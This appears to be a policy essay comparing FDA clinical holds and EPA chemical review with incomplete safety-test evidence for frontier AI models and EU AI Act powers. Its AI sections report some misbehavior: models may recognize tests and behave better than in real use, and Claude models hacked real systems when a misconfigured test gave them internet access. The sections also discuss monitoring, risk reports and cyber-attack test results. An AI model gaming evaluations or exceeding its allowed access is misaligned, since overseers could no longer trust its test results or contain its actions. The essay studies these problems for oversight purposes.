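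The new hold case was still pending when Vanda filed its quarterly report. The court may again not have to decide whether missing information alone is enough to justify a hold, because FDA can still cite the adverse findings in the three-month dog studies.

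## Arguments for and against stopping a study without evidence of danger

Judge Bates ruled that FDA may stop a study because data are missing. He didn't have to decide whether that's a good policy. The case for the insufficient-information ground depends on four premises:

1. People shouldn't have to face a risk that nobody can estimate.
2. The sponsor is in the best position to produce the missing evidence.
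3. The missing evidence could change the decision.
4. Waiting for the evidence costs less than the harm it may prevent.

Anyone who treated the first premise as absolute wouldn't need the other three, but they also couldn't allow the first human trial of any drug. Everyone else needs all four. For example, if the missing study couldn't change FDA's decision, waiting for it wouldn't protect anyone.

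### Unknown risks and consent

Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take risks, often for other people's benefit. If two of the first 50 volunteers had liver problems, the sponsor can say so in the consent form, and later volunteers can decide whether they accept that risk. But a sponsor that skipped the animal studies for a drug nobody has taken before can only tell volunteers that the risks are unknown.

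But adults can accept unknown risks too. Someone with a fatal disease and no treatments left might sensibly prefer an unknown risk to dying of the disease. FDA allowed something similar in the cannabis trial when it let the risk of EVALI, the vaping-related lung injury, be addressed in the consent form.

No routine study would have revealed the cause of EVALI, though. A volunteer who accepts the unavoidable uncertainty of a new drug probably assumes that the sponsor has done the ordinary checks. Volunteers can't verify this because they don't see the IND, and most couldn't interpret a toxicology table if they did, so FDA reviews the file for them.

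The premise is easier to defend if it says only that people shouldn't have to face a risk that the sponsor could have measured with reasonable effort but didn't. The dying patient is still a hard case, because a six-month study may not be a reasonable effort for someone with six months to live. The exceptions for serious diseases in FDA's guidance partly allow for this.

Insisting on safety data also lets FDA give sponsors more freedom in other areas. In 1987 FDA said it left the design of Phase 1 studies to sponsors out of "a desire to remove impediments to innovation". It accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead, and wasn't very worried because it would still have reviewed them for safety. Without the safety data, FDA would have had less reason to trust sponsors with study design.

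### Who should have to find out

The sponsor has the drug, knows how it was made and stands to profit from it, so it's natural to ask the sponsor to do the tests. Also, if FDA had to show danger before it could stop a trial, a sponsor could avoid a hold by not looking for danger.

The United States had roughly that arrangement from 1976 to 2016 for industrial chemicals, such as solvents and the ingredients of plastics, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical and hand over any test data it already had, but it generally didn't have to do any tests.

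According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, EPA could order tests of a chemical only if it first found that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and people or the environment would be substantially exposed to it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called this a "Catch-22" because it's hard to show that a chemical may be risky without any data on it.

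EPA could also order restrictions on a new chemical while it waited for data, but missing information wasn't enough for that either. Under the old text in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), EPA again needed a possible risk or large-scale exposure. Even then, a company could block the order by filing objections within 30 days. EPA then had to ask a federal court for an injunction, unless it accepted the objections. If EPA did nothing within the review period, the company could start production.

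EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data, and most had no test data at all. GAO thought companies mostly didn't test because the tests could take over a year, some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and companies had no incentive to do them. Of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, the agency had ordered tests on fewer than 200.

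EPA had some evidence about each new chemical, because it used computer models to compare the chemical with similar molecules that had already been tested. It believed the models tended to overestimate danger. In a 2001 study of polymers, however, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about algae growth in roughly a quarter of cases.

### What changed for chemicals in 2016

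In 2016 Congress rewrote the law to require EPA to make a decision about every new chemical. Under the current text on GovInfo, if the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, that alone requires EPA to issue an order. The order must ban or limit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The company can start production only if it complies with the order, but it may be able to start while it's still collecting the data.

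The EPA rule is stricter than the FDA rule in two ways. When information is missing, EPA must issue an order, while FDA may choose whether to impose a hold. And if FDA doesn't respond to a new IND within 30 days, the trial can start, whereas a chemical company has to keep waiting if EPA misses its deadline. EPA usually has to refund the company's fee, but that does little to make up for a customer lost during the delay.

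EPA typically met its initial 90-day deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 complained of delays. Some said the delays had damaged relations with customers or given older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the whole industry, and GAO didn't check every claim.

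Twelve of the 19 wanted EPA to be clearer about its process or about what to submit. One suggested that EPA publish the minimum tests it was likely to want. EPA officials replied that the law only requires companies to send what they know or can reasonably find out, so there is no fixed list of tests to do before filing. Drug sponsors, by contrast, can plan around FDA's schedule of animal studies.

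The most serious complaint is that test results don't help companies escape restrictions. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, Engler (2026), a former EPA chemist who now works for a firm that advises chemical companies, told a Senate committee that EPA restricts nearly every new chemical unless it poses a low hazard to both health and the environment. He said there is "no way to test out of a restriction" for the rest, so companies avoid the expense of testing.

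One of Engler's examples is a biodegradable laundry ingredient that might harm aquatic life. The company used EPA's worst-case models to calculate that a single known processing site would have to mix in seven times the ingredient's annual production to exceed the agency's threshold. EPA still imposed a restriction because someone might exceed the threshold in the future.

Engler reported that EPA usually received at least 600 notices for new chemicals a year before 2016, but only 156 in fiscal 2025. The number of new chemicals that companies began to make or import fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. A drop this large is hard to dismiss, even though Engler was speaking for companies that want looser rules, and slow reviews alone might have driven many of them away.

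EPA's backlog cannot fairly be blamed entirely on the clause about missing information. EPA can also restrict a chemical because it "may present" an unreasonable risk, and it usually makes that finding. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted only 13 findings in 2026 that a new chemical or microorganism was "not likely" to present such a risk. Every other completed review ended in a "may present" finding. The backlog was 571 submissions on June 1, down slightly from 584 in January.

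People disagree about the cause of the delays. Senator Jeff Merkley blamed a shortage of staff and the extra work that incomplete submissions create, according to Engler's firm, Bergeson & Campbell. Engler agreed that some submissions are poor but said that even very thorough ones are delayed. In December 2024 EPA began requiring more detailed submissions, which may help with the poor ones.

Congress considered larger changes in 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), which came from House Republicans in January, would have limited EPA to considering uses of a chemical that are intended, known or "reasonably foreseen as more likely than not". That would have addressed Engler's complaint about the laundry ingredient. A Senate draft followed in February. At a March hearing on it, Michal Freedhoff,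 a former head of EPA's chemical safety office, objected that parts of the draft would let some chemicals onto the market without a formal review, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026).

Neither draft has become law. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, explained that Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended only EPA's power to charge fees, which now runs until December 11, 2026. After the elections, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that the outgoing Congress might extend that power again but probably wouldn't change the substance of the law.

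Making a company responsible for the evidence works only if good evidence can get the company what it wants. Before 2016, chemical companies had little reason to test because EPA could rarely require it. If Engler is right, they still have little reason to test because good results don't benefit them much.

### Whether the demands ever stop

Drug sponsors have an advantage over chemical companies because they can get a hold lifted by fixing the deficiencies FDA identified, as GH Research did. But no drug file is ever complete, and sponsors such as MAPS, which received five hold letters, can still worry that FDA will always want one more study.

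The rule's wording and the courts put some limits on what FDA can demand, but neither helps a sponsor quickly, because its study stays on hold during the dispute. Vanda waited almost a year for a ruling and lost. The best protection is for FDA to specify at the start what information would be enough, which is easier for an ordinary tablet than for the first treatment of its kind.

### Fialuridine and the limits of animal tests

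Vanda's complaint that dog studies don't predict harm in people has some force, and the strongest example is a hepatitis B drug called fialuridine. In a 1993 trial, 15 patients were due to take it for six months. Peltz, Glenn and colleagues report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that the results looked promising for the first eight weeks, with a strong effect on the virus and very few side effects. By week 13 the trial was over and seven patients had developed liver failure. Five died, and two survived after emergency liver transplants.

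Researchers had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. None showed signs of liver damage at doses up to 1,000 times the human dose, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory methods. The drug probably damaged the patients' mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. Peltz, Glenn and colleagues cite evidence that human mitochondria, unlike mouse mitochondria, have a transporter that may let the drug in.

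Under FDA's current schedule, a trial like this one would need six-month animal studies first. But the animals' livers had shown so little sign of harm that longer studies in the same species might well have found no problem either, and the trial would then have gone ahead with safety evidence that looked stronger.

Short human trials had also been falsely reassuring. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that fialuridine had already been through four clinical trials without any sign of toxicity. This counts against Vanda's argument based on the patients who had already taken tradipitant, because experience with short treatment can't rule out damage that takes months to appear.

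The most useful missing evidence may have been about the earlier patients. A chemistry review, *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, describes 67 people who took fialuridine for two to four weeks with no liver damage at the time. Within six months of treatment, three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis, and a later re-evaluation suggested that the drug might have been responsible. The review deserves some caution because it also reports seven deaths in the 1993 trial instead of five. But if its account of the earlier patients is right, following them for longer could have done more good than testing the drug on another group of dogs.

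Later laboratory tests were better at detecting fialuridine's toxicity. In one test, the drug was at least 20 times more toxic to human liver cells than to rat liver cells. Glenn Peltz and colleagues also detected the toxicity in mice with partly human livers. A regulator with access to these methods could ask for more informative evidence than a standard animal study, which is a good argument for FDA's recent openness to non-animal evidence.

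### TGN1412 and the file that seemed sufficient

TGN1412 was an antibody for treating leukemia and autoimmune diseases. It strongly activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. British regulators allowed a first human trial, and on March 13, 2006, doctors in London gave it to six healthy men at about the same time. All six had a life-threatening immune reaction and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, but some had permanent injuries.

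The company had a good reason to rely on its monkey studies. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, explains that the outer part of the CD28 receptor is identical in humans and the monkeys the company used. The monkeys received between 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram, and the results seemed reassuring. Investigators later checked whether contamination had caused the reaction, but the drug was pure and correctly made.

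The monkeys differed from humans in a way nobody knew about in 2006. Human effector memory T cells carry CD28, and TGN1412 activated them. The same cells in the monkeys lack CD28, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. Waibler, Sender and colleagues showed in the laboratory that TGN1412 produced a strong, lasting signal in human T cells and none in monkey T cells (*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, 2008).

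The right test on human cells might therefore have given a warning, but someone had to think of asking for it. There was some reason to ask, since scientists already knew that molecules of this kind could make T cells release inflammatory chemicals, as *Living in LALA land?* points out. Still, a regulator that only checked the file against a list of standard studies would have found little to object to.

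If the doctors had treated one man and waited a day, they could have spared the other five. That simple change to the protocol would have helped more than most extra studies. It wouldn't have worked for fialuridine, because the damage took weeks to appear. Doctors examined those patients and tested their blood every week or two, but five still died.

These two trials are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often animal studies fail. When a drug destroys dogs' livers, the company usually drops it, and nobody learns what it would have done to patients. The trials do show that a missing study is worth waiting for only if it could reveal the problem.

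### What six months of waiting is worth

Waiting for the missing study is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, where *p* is the chance that the study reveals serious toxicity, *H* is the harm avoided if it does, and *L* is the loss from a six-month delay. *H* must be more than 50 times *L* if *p* is 2%, but only more than five times *L* if *p* is 20%.

Suppose a company wants to test a drug on 100 patients, and an animal study is missing. If the drug has the kind of toxicity the study could reveal, ten patients will suffer serious injuries before doctors notice and stop the trial, so *H* is ten injuries.

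The delay also hurts people. Suppose the drug has a one in ten chance of reaching the market, where it would prevent 20 equally serious injuries a year. If it reached the market, a six-month delay would mean ten injuries it could have prevented. Multiplying those ten injuries by the one in ten chance of success gives a *C* of one injury.

| | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that waiting prevents, on average | 0.2 | 2 |
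| The same, if half of the study's alarms are false | 0.1 | 1 |
| Injuries that the delay causes, on average | 1 | 1 |

The delay breaks even at 10%. At 2% it does five times as much harm as it prevents, while at 20% it prevents twice as much as it causes. False alarms weaken the case for waiting. If half of the toxic effects found in animals would never occur in people, waiting at 20% only breaks even, and this doesn't count the good drugs that companies would abandon because of a false alarm.

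These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. If the drug treats motion sickness, a six-month delay injures almost nobody, so waiting makes sense even at 2%. Waiting is a mistake even at 20% if the drug would prevent 200 serious injuries a year instead of 20, because the delay then leads to ten injuries. If the possible harm is very large or permanent, such as VERVE-101 altering eggs or sperm, even a small chance of it could justify a long wait.

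The hold may also set a company back by less than the full six months, because the company often needs to do the missing study before it can sell the drug anyway. FDA can reduce the setback further with a partial hold, like the one that still allowed Vanda to run shorter trials, because the sponsor can keep learning about the drug while it does the missing study.

Adding up injuries like this counts everyone's equally, which some people will reject. Going ahead puts the trial's participants at risk, while most of the people harmed by waiting are future patients. Many people think it's worse to injure a volunteer than to be late in helping a stranger. If an injury in the trial counts double, the break-even point falls from 10% to 5%.

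The hardest number to find is *p*. Reviewers can't get it from the study of FDA's 2013 hold letters because the researchers didn't report what the missing studies eventually found. They have to estimate it from similar drugs and the sponsor's earlier studies. Clean results from shorter studies suggest a low figure if doctors have used that class of drugs for decades, while adverse findings like those in Vanda's three-month dog studies suggest a higher one.

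The case for waiting is strongest when there is already a warning sign, as there was with tradipitant and GH001. This makes holds based purely on missing data harder to defend. Without a warning sign, FDA has to rely on how serious the harm might be, or on how little would be lost by waiting.

FDA officials may also be too ready to wait. If a volunteer dies in a trial, everyone knows who died and who let the trial start, but if a useful drug arrives six months late, the patients who needed it sooner may never know it could have helped them. Frances Kelsey became famous for keeping thalidomide off the market, and it's hard to think of an official who became equally famous for approving a good drug quickly. An official who fears blame may act as if *H* were several times larger than it is.

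Sponsors have the opposite bias because they lose money while they wait. The 30-day default and FDA's duty to give written reasons also work against excessive caution. In 1987 FDA wrote that it was "sensitive to the potential costs and disruptiveness of a clinical hold", although it was discussing holds over study design. But the insufficient-information ground doesn't require FDA to estimate how much a delay will harm patients, so an official can impose a hold without comparing that harm with the risk of letting the study proceed.

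## What incomplete test evidence means for an AI model

An FDA reviewer can usually name the study that a drug file lacks, because sponsors have run the same kinds of study for decades. AI testing is much younger, and testers have to keep replacing their tests as models improve. A government would need some idea of what complete test evidence looks like before it could delay a release because the evidence was incomplete.

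### Who tests models, and what they publish

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable at any given time, do much of the testing themselves. They measure what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, and try to get around its safeguards. They also run alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends, often in simulated situations where it has a chance to misbehave.

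OpenAI's safety overview for its model GPT-6 Astra covers safeguards and alignment. The company retried jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do something it should refuse) from earlier testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones. It also reported that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries.

Developers let some outsiders test their models too. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after studying the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The British government has its own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI).

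Developers publish much of this in a system card, which describes a model's test results and safeguards and is released with the model. In a risk report, which is broader, a developer argues how much danger its models pose overall, including models the public can't use yet. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of a model helping to cause a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

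Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter presents an argument in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of its limitations. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### Six ways the evidence can fall short

Sometimes test evidence is incomplete because nobody has run the test on a particular model. AISI's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives AISI's results for three models, all from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, but no results for them are available yet.

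Testers may also have used an earlier version of the model. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version then finished it six times and beat an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain the difference on The Last Ones. But anyone who relied on the first results wouldn't have known that the newer version could beat the control system.

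A model's score also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out its abilities (elicitation). When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it had little time and used fairly simple software to run the model. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. The time allowed for each run can by itself make a large difference. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, more than half of those successes would have been recorded as failures.

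Other tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but would have needed harder ones to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

An easy test can also hide how much room for improvement is left. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

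The fifth problem is that an AI model may recognize that it's being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Animal studies have no good equivalent, because a drug's toxicity doesn't depend on whether the animal knows it's being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that test awareness had weakened the alignment results. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

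A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the setup, so it did have access.

Finally, the evidence may exist but stay secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a lot of private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described the important redactions. The evidence was incomplete for the public but not for METR. A regulator that could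 read confidential files, as FDA does with INDs, might not have this gap.

### The Zero Energy results

AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks had a weak route built in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

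| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI rates both successful models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own policy, and AISI thought the results supported that rating.

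AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, so the public version may differ.

The missing defenders and the setup error made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The result is still informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. I consider it strong evidence of a dangerous ability, so a government worried about the two models' hacking skills wouldn't need to argue that evidence of them was missing. The government might still lack evidence that the safeguards work, which this test wasn't meant to provide.

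### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can break into that network, at least under the test's conditions, but a failure to break in shows only that it didn't succeed that time.

Mythos Preview's first wins on The Last Ones, three in ten attempts, suggest a 30% chance of success on each attempt. If a model has that chance, a tester who makes only three attempts will see nothing but failures about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With ten attempts, this happens only about 3% of the time.

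A model that fails a test ten times in a row may still be able to pass it occasionally. A model with a 10% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who used that model 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, all 20 would cost about $3,400.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, and it accounts only for chance. If the tester gave the model poor tools, a thousand failures wouldn't show what it could do with good ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are good evidence that it's a much worse hacker than its successors, but they can't rule out that someone could eventually get it to break into a hardened network.

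One clear case proves that a model can misbehave, but finding no cases may only mean that people looked in the wrong place. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

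Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incident as severe. This negative result is much stronger evidence than the first one because the second search was far wider and also found all four known incidents again. A tester who wants people to believe a negative result should show that the method detects the problem when it's there.

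### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for the models it had on July 15, up from "very low" in its previous rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the new rating in October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published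 evidence suggested.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm without someone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. METR's agreement rested mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so it would weaken as Anthropic built more capable models, even if nothing else changed.

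Jurkovic and colleagues thought a catastrophe was unlikely and, separately, that Anthropic's evidence proved too little. A toxicologist might similarly expect a tablet to be harmless at a tiny dose and still reject a dog study because the laboratory mixed up the animals. METR didn't announce that it had found a dangerously misaligned model. Its second conclusion was a judgment about the evidence, since better evidence about the same models could have changed it.

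The judgment is limited because METR based its review, which it called "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic may have had useful evidence that it didn't include. A regulator could treat any such omission as Anthropic's problem, much as Judge Bates expected Vanda's submission to stand on its own. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

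"Confidently ruling out" is also a higher standard than FDA's. FDA asks whether a file has enough information to assess the risks, and no drug file rules out all harm. METR thought it could make a reasonable guess about the risk, so an official who applied FDA's wording to this report might have allowed the models to be released.

METR had similar doubts about other parts of Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR took them into account in an updated review. This exchange was a little like a sponsor answering a hold letter, but METR, unlike the FDA, had no power to impose a hold.

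In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access than before. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

### Claude Opus 4 and the rule that Anthropic changed

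Anthropic once had a rule under which a lack of assurance was enough to require action. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the first time. These stricter safeguards were meant for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model, but announced that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It hadn't concluded that the model had the ability. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as though it had crossed a danger threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it.

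The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters aimed narrowly at weapons questions. Anthropic kept the ordinary safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it released on the same day, so the rule distinguished between models.

This example shows that a trigger can work without proof of danger, but it didn't work like a clinical hold, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and released the model with them. That was closer to letting a trial start with stricter monitoring than to stopping it until new data arrived. The policy would have constrained Anthropic more if the safeguards hadn't been ready, because Anthropic had also committed to holding back a model it couldn't adequately protect.

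Anthropic replaced that policy in early 2026. Version 3 relies more on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, over the change. Calvin complained that the new version drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

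Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had delayed Mythos and kept very strong safeguards against biological misuse, at a cost to its business. But he justified the biological safeguards by citing worrying trial results and potential misuse attempts that Anthropic had seen and blocked. In 2025, by contrast, the company had acted because it lacked reassurance. If Calvin describes the new policy correctly, a review like METR's, which finds the evidence inadequate but the risk probably low, wouldn't commit Anthropic to slowing down.

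### Which gaps a developer can fill

When test evidence for an AI model is incomplete, the important question is what it would take to fill the gap, as it is when a drug study was never done, was done badly or could not be done.

| Gap | What would fill it | Can the developer do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Running it | Usually, if the test exists |
| Testers used an earlier version | Repeating the test on the final one | Yes, if it stops changing the model first |
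| Testers made too little effort | More time, better tools and more attempts | Mostly, but someone has to decide when to stop |
| The test was too easy | A harder test | Sometimes, after months of work |
| The model may have recognized the test | A reliable way to tell how it behaves when it isn't being tested | Not with confidence |
| The results are secret | Showing them to a regulator in confidence | Yes |

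The first two gaps can be quick to fill. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days. A harder test takes longer to build, and someone other than the developer may have to build it. Zero Energy took five months to build and no longer separates OpenAI's two newest models by success rate, although AISI can still compare how long they take and what they cost. If a government asked for an upper limit on a model's abilities, the developer would need a test that the model fails. By the time someone had built one, the developer might have a better model.

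The hardest gap concerns how a model behaves when the stakes are real. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or just better at the tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle that.

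More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions either. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had access to evidence that the public couldn't see. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what to conclude from it.

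## Whether current AI laws and bills let missing evidence stop a release

Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a model, and the file it gave the government has no usable test of whether the model would try to escape human control. Depending on the law, a regulator might have up to four powers:

- to demand the missing results
- to fine the developer for not supplying them
- to block the release because other evidence shows that the model is dangerous
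- to block the release because there isn't enough evidence to judge

FDA uses the last of these powers when it cites the insufficient-information ground. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, California or New York clearly includes it. EU law comes closest, and some bills in the US Congress would go further.

Demands and fines can pressure a developer, but they don't amount to a release hold. Unlike a clinical hold, which a drug sponsor can't pay to lift, a fine lets a developer keep selling its model once it pays.

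### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave), and to assess and reduce the risks.

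A developer that skips these tests breaks the law even if its model is harmless. But the developer doesn't need approval to release the model, and the Act has no equivalent of FDA's 30-day wait. The European Commission has to intervene under Articles 91 to 93 to stop a release.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation the developer must keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

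If a developer's answers are "insufficient" to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can request access to the model and its source code. FDA's rule uses nearly the same word, but FDA stops the study until the sponsor supplies the missing information, while the EU's first response is to let the regulator collect it. That could work well if the developer never ran an existing test, but it wouldn't help much if the model may have recognized that it was being tested, because the AI Office has no reliable way to solve that problem either.

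Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright
- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

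Only the clause on reducing risks explicitly requires a concern about danger. Read literally, the clause on restrictions would let the Commission keep a model off the market because its developer hadn't produced the evidence Article 55 requires.

The developer could reasonably reply that it would be strange if the Commission needed a substantiated concern to request a better safety filter but not to withdraw the whole model. EU authorities must also act proportionately, so the Commission would probably have to request the information and try to evaluate the model before restricting it. If the developer refused both, the Commission would have a strong case, because it would have no other way to assess the risk. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had cooperated fully and nobody knew how to run a better test.

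The Act's enforcement powers may also come too late to stop a release. A regulator can only "withdraw" or "recall" a model that is already available. The power to restrict availability might cover an unreleased model, but the Act doesn't reserve any time before release for the AI Office to review the evidence. The Office may at least know that a model is coming, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

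Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving an incomplete answer, refusing access to the model or ignoring a restriction. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion, which is probably enough to make it submit most test results it already has.

The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 and its power to fine started a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. These powers are four months old, so courts have had little chance to settle what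 the restriction clause means.

### The model report in the EU's Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what a good risk assessment looks like. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply.

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must write a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the model, the tests and the safeguards, explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is similar to the part of an IND in which a sponsor explains why a trial is reasonably safe.

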